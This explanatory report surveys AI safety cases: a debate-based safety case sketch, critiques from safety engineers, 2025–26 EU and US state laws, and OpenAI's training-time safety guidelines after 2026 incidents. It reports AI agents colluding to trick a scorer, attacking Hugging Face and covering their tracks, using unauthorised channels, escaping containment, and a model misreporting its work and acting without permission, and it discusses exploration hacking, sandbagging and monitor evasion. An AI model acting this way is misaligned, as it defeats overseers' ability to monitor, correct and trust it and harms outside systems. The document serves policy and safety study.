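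The company trains the agent through debates between two AIs, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each claim is true. The debate goes into finer detail on one disputed claim at a time until it reaches a claim simple enough for a simulated human judge to decide. Training then rewards both AIs according to the result, under rules that should make honesty the best strategy for each.

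The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do much better by changing how it plays.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company is using the agent.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The biggest threat to the claim that training reaches an equilibrium is "exploration hacking". A debater might never try a strong counterargument, to hide it from people or to keep training from reinforcing it. Training can only reward what the AI tries, so the debates could settle into a pattern that looks like good play but isn't. The company would need an "exploration guarantee", evidence that neither AI is passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator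 against it. If the prover's score doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee. They also have only a hunch that exploration hacking is the main way for training to go wrong, so they leave the box for that evidence empty.

The claim that an equilibrium produces correct answers is hard to test, because people can't always tell whether a superhuman agent's answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, that examines every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about all of them. They hope that a debate between two skilled players will usually reach the same answer by following a single line of argument, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better.

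For this to work, debate has to match the imaginary process, and the imaginary process has to find the truth. Debate might not match it if a dishonest debater can win with an "obfuscated argument", one that contains a flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues believe that their new form of debate prevents this, but only if small changes in the probabilities given to the process do not change its conclusion. They call this condition stability, and they have no evidence for it either. If a question fails the condition, the debate returns no answer, so the method remains safe but becomes less useful.

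The imaginary process could also reach false conclusions. Random mistakes by human judges should cancel out during training, but shared biases would not. A debater could use the same word in different senses in two smaller claims, and a judge who sees only one of the claims would not notice. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The safety case also claims that continued training should correct the agent if it starts to behave worse during use. The company continues to put every answer and action through a debate and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This works only if the agent can't do serious harm before the correction, so it would not be enough protection if one bad action by an AI could be fatal.

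To support the claim that a few errors are tolerable, the company would work out how many bad actions the agent needs for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is part of a deliberate plan. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one session and at most 1 in 200 is bad, so that it takes at most 10 bad actions. That is enough for sabotage that requires 5 bad actions, but not for sabotage that requires 30. Resetting the data centre matters because an agent that could coordinate across three sessions might reach 30. The company would also run several debates about the final paper and reject the paper if it fails any of them.

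Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be used in settings where a few errors are harmless. They hope such a case could justify letting an earlier system help with alignment research under careful conditions. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right about automated research, an agent that is usually correct would not be enough for this. Irving and Pfau have since taken this work to Sequent.

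### What 95% confidence in each claim adds up to

The sketch treats each claim as simply true or false, but Buhl and colleagues would prefer a real safety case to use probabilities. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of its four claims, and the claims are independent. The chance that all four are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The reviewer was nearly sure of each claim but should still expect about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong. The argument therefore guarantees only 81% confidence in safety, though the chance of disaster may be lower than 19% because the agent may be harmless even if the argument fails. If the company must show with this argument alone that the risk is below 0.1%, the reviewer needs to be about 99.975% sure of each claim, which is hard to imagine for a claim about the biases of human judges.

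Each uncertain claim that a safety case depends on lowers confidence in its conclusion, whereas a mathematical proof with a thousand valid steps is as certain as its assumptions. Proofs can still help, and the debate sketch calls for them in two places, including to show that the new form of debate matches the imaginary process. But they can't show that the company's actual judges, computers and staff will behave as the proof assumes. MIRI wanted a formal understanding that would justify confidence in advance, while a safety case lets a developer combine proofs with tests and expert judgement and accept some remaining doubt.

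The weakest claim limits confidence in the whole case. Suppose the reviewer's confidence that training reached an equilibrium falls to 50%, because nobody can provide an exploration guarantee. Confidence in the whole case then drops to about 43%. Making the other three claims completely certain would raise it only to 50%, while restoring the weak claim to 95% would raise it to 81%. A developer could therefore add hundreds of pages of good evidence for the stronger claims and hardly improve the case. Wentworth's worry about researchers who prefer tractable problems applies here, because researchers will tend to gather the most evidence for the claims that are easiest to test.

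Independence matters less in this example than it did for the ten experiments that shared a faulty theory. If all four claims always failed together, confidence in the case would be 95%, and if no two ever failed together, it would be 80%. Independence matters much more when a developer offers two separate arguments for the same conclusion. If each has an 81% chance of holding and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 4%. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine independent arguments so that a safety case can be decent even if none of its arguments is flawless.

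Justifying the 95% is the hard part. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they do not yet know how to quantify confidence in the various arguments. Until someone can, a number in a safety case will mostly reflect what its writer or reviewer believes. It can still make disagreements easier to see, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a measured failure rate.

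### What the safety engineers object to

*Safety cases for frontier AI* and the paper by Clymer and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues objected that alignment researchers had adopted the name but left out much of the method. If so, the method's record in aviation or nuclear power is little reason to trust safety cases for AI.

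Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that alignment researchers have mostly used the safety case to justify releasing a model that already exists. In the older industries, it influences decisions from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, with test flights as only one part of the evidence. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept a developer's claim that a system is safe merely because tests on the finished version found no problems.

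They give an example of how a fuller case might deal with chemical and biological weapons. The developer first asks why a model knows about them and finds that its training text includes the relevant science. The text is too large to filter completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk and side effects, such as the model flattering its users more. A reviewer can see why the developer made each choice and what it left unsolved.

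Feakins and colleagues also found smaller problems. In one safety case template, no argument connects a claim about cyberattacks to the evidence for it. They think Hilton and colleagues imply that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, when it probably matters more as systems become dangerous. They also object to a separate safety case for a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. None of the papers they list had been formally peer reviewed.

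The institute had already conceded some of this. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in an article about the 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues that they can't yet write "full and correct safety cases" because they don't know how to make robust arguments that frontier AI is safe. They don't even know how best to word the main claim. They also describe a safety case that evolves throughout development and helps engineers decide how to train a model. The institute called its first template a proof of concept and said a full case would include arguments about safety culture and staff training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers mention such things, but say the papers give little detail.

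The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because two of its four main claims are about how the company trains the agent. A developer would have to choose the training method with the safety case in mind and collect evidence during training, since tests on a finished model could not support those claims alone. But the sketch starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so it does not help anyone decide whether to build that model.

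Timing matters for the standard because a company that has finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. Before training, it can change the design or cancel the project at a much lower cost. OpenAI's 2026 proposal to use safety cases for training runs therefore moves partway towards the older practice.

The engineers' methods would not supply the missing evidence, however. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods will probably struggle with the uncertainty of advanced AI, and that mathematical verification is unlikely to cope with such large networks. A thorough record of hazards can show that nobody knows whether a model is deceptive, but it can't determine whether the model is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that, across the wider field, AI companies' emerging safety practices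 often fit poorly with established risk management, but also that most AI-specific standards were meant for narrower systems.

### Whether it is a mistake to argue for safety

Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), on Redwood Research's blog. He argues that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" because it makes them try to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they report the evidence about risk. Even honest people who set out to defend a conclusion may stop looking for problems once they have a convincing argument.

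One reader of Greenblatt's post replied that the document's name would make little difference, because researchers who wouldn't mention an extreme danger in a safety case probably wouldn't mention it in a risk report either. Feakins and colleagues argue more convincingly that a proper safety case should itself collect evidence about risk throughout development. On their view, Greenblatt has identified a fault in the alignment community's version of the method, not in safety cases generally. But Haddon-Cave had a similar concern about the safety case for a military aircraft, in an industry with long experience of the method, so following established practice does not remove the problem.

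Clymer and colleagues had anticipated the problem and recommended that a separate team of outside experts write a risk case, so that regulators could hear both sides as if the AI were on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the original proposal was for risk cases to replace safety cases. That is a reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but it does not show that a regulator would be worse off with both.

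A safety case needs people who try to disprove it, and AI safety has few established ways to provide them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers should organise their evidence as safety cases because they have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, which a good average score can't do. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to disprove its central claim. One person assessed all ten papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Even then, most research would lack the kind of checking that a safety case needs.

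The method may also require more than companies can deliver. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases for ASL-4, Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet obvious how to rule out some threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that a strong case for AI better than the top human experts would very likely need at least the fifth level of security on RAND's scale, which RAND considered impossible at present. Companies could accept a lower threshold, but Greenblatt expects the resulting safety cases to have only a small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones.

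## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 ask developers to show

If companies are unlikely to make strong safety cases voluntarily, governments could require them to. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the European Union and three American states adopted rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. The states mostly require a company to publish and follow its own safety policy.

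### The rules in each place

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from their most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the Act. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

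California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its central requirement, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, is that large developers write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". Developers must also publish reports on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. A year later Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will approve independent organisations that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to use these organisations, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

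New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and share enforcement with the Attorney General.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

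| Rule | What the developer must show | Who receives it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Why a model's systemic risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, model reports and incident reports | The public and a state office | The Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | Nothing, because assessment is optional | Whoever hires the assessor | An assessor approved by the state |
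| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and state officials | A state office and the Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit | The public and state officials | A private auditor and the Attorney General |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 partly overlaps with these laws but has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A company that broke the accord might damage its reputation, but officials could not fine it.

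### From a legal duty to a filed document

The Code's most demanding requirement is that a company justify its claim that a model's risk is acceptable. The company gets there in five steps:

1. In its framework, it defines tiers of risk for each danger. It must always cover four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
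2. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back or restrict the model if necessary.
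5. It explains all this in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

Suppose that, under a company's framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control when it completes half of a set of sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. A new model completes 31% of them undetected. The company adds 10 percentage points because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. The total, 41%, is still below the 50% threshold.

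The Model Report would contain these figures and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It would explain why a model below the line is safe enough and what would undermine that conclusion, such as giving the model new tools. It would describe how the company decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

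An official could quickly spot a missing safety margin or a model released after scoring 55%. They would find it much harder to show that the threshold should have been 20%, or that the model had underperformed on purpose. Samwald and colleagues count deliberate underperformance as a form of deception, so a company can't ignore the possibility, but nobody has a dependable test for it.

This justification is close to a safety case, and includes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. But the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The company proposes what level of risk is acceptable, and an official who disagrees has to explain why.

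Much of the remaining paperwork covers how the company runs itself. METR (2025) marked up a framework to show which parts came from the Code, and the framework's headings include resource allocation, risk culture, record keeping and a changelog.

### Why the laws ask for documents

An official who accuses a company of breaking the law must specify the violation and prove it. In Illinois, the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect the main penalties. Nobody can yet prove what goals a large model has, so if a law banned models with bad goals, a company could call its own experts to dispute every accusation. An official can much more easily prove that a company failed to publish a document or missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

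The same need explains why the state laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 500 trillion operations a second, crosses the threshold after about 230 days. An official can check this from the company's records without knowing how the model behaves. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and the threshold will cover more models as chips improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

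Duties that are hard to check tend to get rewritten or delayed. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 at the earliest. The official reasons were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

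The Code lists a model's misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources of risk. But a company must define its tiers by what a model can do, and may choose whether to include what the model tends to do. This reverses the priorities of early alignment researchers, who expected a superintelligence to be capable of almost anything and so cared mostly about its goals.

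Illinois treats deception by a model as an event to be reported. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Investigators can look for this in a company's logs without settling what the model's goals were.

The Illinois audit is also narrow. SB 315 requires the auditor to report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and on its internal controls, but not on whether the model is safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from making companies document their processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work as intended, which is a real improvement. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies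 disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

### Whether the laws followed the companies

Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months. All three came well before the Code and SB 53, so these laws can't have been the original reason for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is better evidence of the laws' effects, because it explains how the company's existing practices fit the new rules.

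The laws' requirements also resemble what companies were already doing. Illinois requires a framework to cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards for models that cross them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Developers must publish a report on each model, but they can include the information in a system card, which leading companies already publish. The Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of such models accept as best, although it often requires the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice.

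Several bills asked for more than the laws that came out of them:

- In August 2025, SB 53 still required annual independent audits, as a summary by LegiPlex shows. The final law does not.
- An earlier SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum and "advanced" safety standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standards.
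- New York replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's wording. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025.
- Illinois kept its audits but moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

Companies influenced some of this legislation. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Anthropic was one of several parties whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. The California bills, however, came from other groups. The official analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy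 groups as sponsors, and a group called Fathom sponsored SB 813.

A company that supports a bill may sincerely want regulation, or it may like a law that requires little beyond what it already does. Lobbying is also only one possible reason for the weaker final texts. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. Copying California gave New York some protection against that complaint.

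The state laws therefore mostly made existing practice compulsory, but the EU went further. Anthropic gave up its fixed safety margin in October 2024 because it could not measure one reliably. Nine months later, the EU's Code required a margin for every systemic risk, though it did not specify a size. The Code also requires signatories to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with no exception for developers whose rivals are careless.

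This matters for Anthropic, which has signed the Code. Since February 2026, its policy has allowed it to cite rivals' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic might try to include the same allowance in its criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept it. European law may therefore hold the company to part of a promise it has withdrawn elsewhere.

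### Enforceable promises and easy paperwork

The best argument for these laws is that companies face consequences for breaking their safety promises. When a company broke or weakened its safety policy in 2024, outsiders could only criticise it. Under SB 315, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. It is also barred from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules make it riskier to claim safeguards that don't exist, though they don't require anyone to solve alignment.

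These laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a promise as vague as Anthropic's to "strongly consider" pausing is hard to break. SB 315 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a long explanation with its February 2026 rewrite, so it could probably have made the same changes under this rule. An auditor could then certify that the company had complied with the weaker policy.

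The penalties in Illinois are small, too. The law applies to companies with revenues above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Delaying a model for a few weeks could easily cost the company more.

The quality of an audit also depends on who does it and what they can see. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Officials who ask for the report may get a version with trade secrets removed. Even without a fee, investigators can find it difficult to be independent of the developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family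 as those that took part in the attack.

The complaint about paperwork therefore applies more to the state laws than to the EU's rules. A company can comply fully with SB 315 while following a poor framework. In the EU, an official can read the argument for releasing a model and reject it, though that power matters much more if the AI Office has the staff and confidence to use it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

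The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mondaq describes such requests as preliminary to formal proceedings. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model.

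The Hugging Face attack has raised a more basic question: whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, Yicai, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they learn their model was involved. But the models were being tested when they broke out, and some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market.

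Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules don't apply during testing but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The outlet notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. By then the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that campaigners were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. None of these accounts mentions a fine. The change to the Act that took effect on 2 December bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but it doesn't address the duties of frontier developers.

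As the Commission reads the rules, a company can be liable if a model escapes, but the EU would not enforce them against a dangerous test that happened to stay contained. Illinois law is clearer about models used inside the company. A developer's framework must cover the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. But developers do not have to have a framework until January 2028.

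## OpenAI's call for safety cases after the incidents of 2026

While European officials and lawyers argued about whether the law covers models in testing, OpenAI proposed its own standard for training them. Its agents had just behaved very badly before release, though the evidence had looked fairly good a few months earlier. OpenAI is therefore a good case for asking whether a company raises its standard when the evidence gets worse.

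At the end of March, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, described the state of alignment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He wrote that more capable models were also more aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written rules. But he thought the improvement was too small for the higher stakes, and that developers had not fully solved dishonesty, cheating for reward or resistance to attackers. He disagreed with people who thought alignment was already good enough for an automated researcher to take over the work, partly because companies would keep using AI for riskier tasks in the meantime.

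Barak thought the best news might be that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion. Developers could therefore use models to monitor other models, and alignment had kept improving even though people could no longer supervise everything reliably. He warned that if models started scheming, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were.

### The July attack and its investigators

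In 2026, AI agents from several companies accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. In the best-documented case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately helped each other cheat on a cybersecurity test between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's repost of the report's opening (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that their agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also investigated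 and wrote its own report, which the outside investigators did not see before publication and whose claims they did not check.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong complained that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

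Even within those limits, the findings undermined Barak's best news, because the agents had colluded on a large scale. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* adds that they did "extensive research" on how to cover their tracks. In their chains of thought, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. But a developer who uses models to monitor other models still has to worry that they might help each other cheat.

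METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

### Pauses and promises

After the attack, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters where its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and later let this work resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*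 (2026) says the hold ended on 28 August.

OpenAI also said it took the August measures because it had determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had defined that level earlier, so it was partly applying an old rule to a more capable model.

The measures required more computing and interrupted other engineering work. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of production engineering projects had stopped while the company concentrated on security.

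Anthropic also slowed down, reporting in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so with employee-level access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Evaluators with this access could look for problems that a company had not thought to mention or had chosen not to disclose.

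Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI now wrote safety cases before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model significantly more capable. According to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he explained that older company policies had focused more on releasing finished models than on how companies developed them.

### What must be argued before training continues

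OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September. They require the company to argue that three layers of protection are good enough for a training run to begin or continue.

The first is alignment training, which should make the model less likely to misbehave at all. Staff and AI agents review the training tasks and repair any that would let a model score well by cheating. They also adjust the graders, the programs that score the model's attempts, to penalise cheating. To keep the model's chain of thought useful for monitoring, graders should not see it. The evidence includes alignment tests, comparisons with earlier runs and attempts to provoke the worst behaviour. Developers also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express reports that they should set limits that block the run.

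The second layer is containment, which should limit the damage a misaligned model can do. OpenAI wants teams to repeatedly attack its own sandboxes and research systems, using saved copies of the models in training, and fix the weaknesses they find. The company must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them.

Monitoring is the third layer, and OpenAI wants it to have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all the misbehaviour it is designed to detect. Developers can measure recall only for kinds of misbehaviour they already know about. Suppose a run produces a million records, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor with 99% recall would catch 99 of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of the harmless records, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in eleven would be real. Somebody has to check the alerts quickly,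 so the guidelines set a time limit for acknowledging priority alerts, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges them in time.

Clymer and colleagues called safety arguments based on containment and monitoring "control arguments". OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training because, as it wrote in November, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A training run could therefore meet this standard while alignment remained unsolved.

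Once the training team has answered a colleague's written dissent, the head of safety, the chief scientist and the research lead or vice-president can each veto the run. Bu reports that the senior leader in charge of the run is also accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. The same person may therefore be responsible for a run and for reviewing it, although the head of safety and the chief scientist can still stop it. A committee of OpenAI's board gets access to the safety case. The company must also have a plan for immediately pausing every run that depends on the case if a new problem might invalidate it.

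Under OpenAI's proposal, researchers would run experiments after a serious incident to find out which part of training caused the misbehaviour. They would also trace where else the company had used the model, for example to write training data for another one, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reports. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings. METR had called for such investigations in July, but wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review them.

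In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worried that a list of known risks leaves out those nobody has thought of. He also wanted an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right, because blocking an attempt doesn't make the model better aligned.

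Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected more fundamentally that OpenAI was assuming its training must go ahead and then trying to minimise incidents. He would allow the training only if OpenAI could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it might be catastrophic. The guidelines, as Mowshowitz summarises them, don't settle this disagreement, because they include a check that the list of remaining risks is complete but no maximum acceptable risk.

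### A standard that applies before release

The September guidelines apply during training, so they partly address the complaint of Feakins and colleagues about safety cases for finished models. As recently as May, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered released models and, in some cases, models the company used internally.

The idea of restricting training predates OpenAI's call for safety cases. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In 2024, Anthropic wrote in its sketches of safety cases that a safety case should ideally limit the probability of catastrophe from "training or deploying" a system. OpenAI added a requirement to make a safety case for every frontier reinforcement learning run, before anyone has shown that the model is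 dangerous.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra about going ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions.

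The decision is useful evidence because outsiders had not seen the test results. No attack had forced OpenAI to act, and its rival Anthropic had released a stronger model the week before. But OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model it had already released, so it enforced its existing standard without necessarily raising it. It also had commercial reasons to stop, since customers do not want a model that lies about its work. Altman called the decision "normal course" and said the model would not have been good for users.

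### Evidence and pressure

The dates help to separate what OpenAI learned from what others did to it.

| Date in 2026 | Events and decisions at OpenAI | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The attack becomes public |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that Astra may be at the Critical level | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its pauses | |
| Early September | | Senator Josh Hawley opens a probe |
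| 12–14 September | Altman promises embedded evaluators and describes OpenAI's safety cases | Amodei calls for evaluators |
| 20 September | Another agent reaches the internet during training, which leads to a new pause | |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its guidelines and confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida's attorney general asks a court to halt ChatGPT's development |
| 30 September | | An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into several AI companies |

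Neither the Senate probe nor the Florida case can explain the August pauses, because both came later. OpenAI was already asking for more evidence of alignment before its largest run, which is the basic idea of the September guidelines. It had also begun writing safety cases before the second escape and the Florida case. The FTC inquiry is harder to rule out as a cause, because Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may therefore have known about it when it changed its rules.

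The dates don't show whether OpenAI was responding to what the July attack revealed or to the embarrassment it caused. Earlier warnings that outsiders hadn't heard help distinguish the two. *The New York Times*, in an article republished as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees told executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. A spokesperson said that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously.

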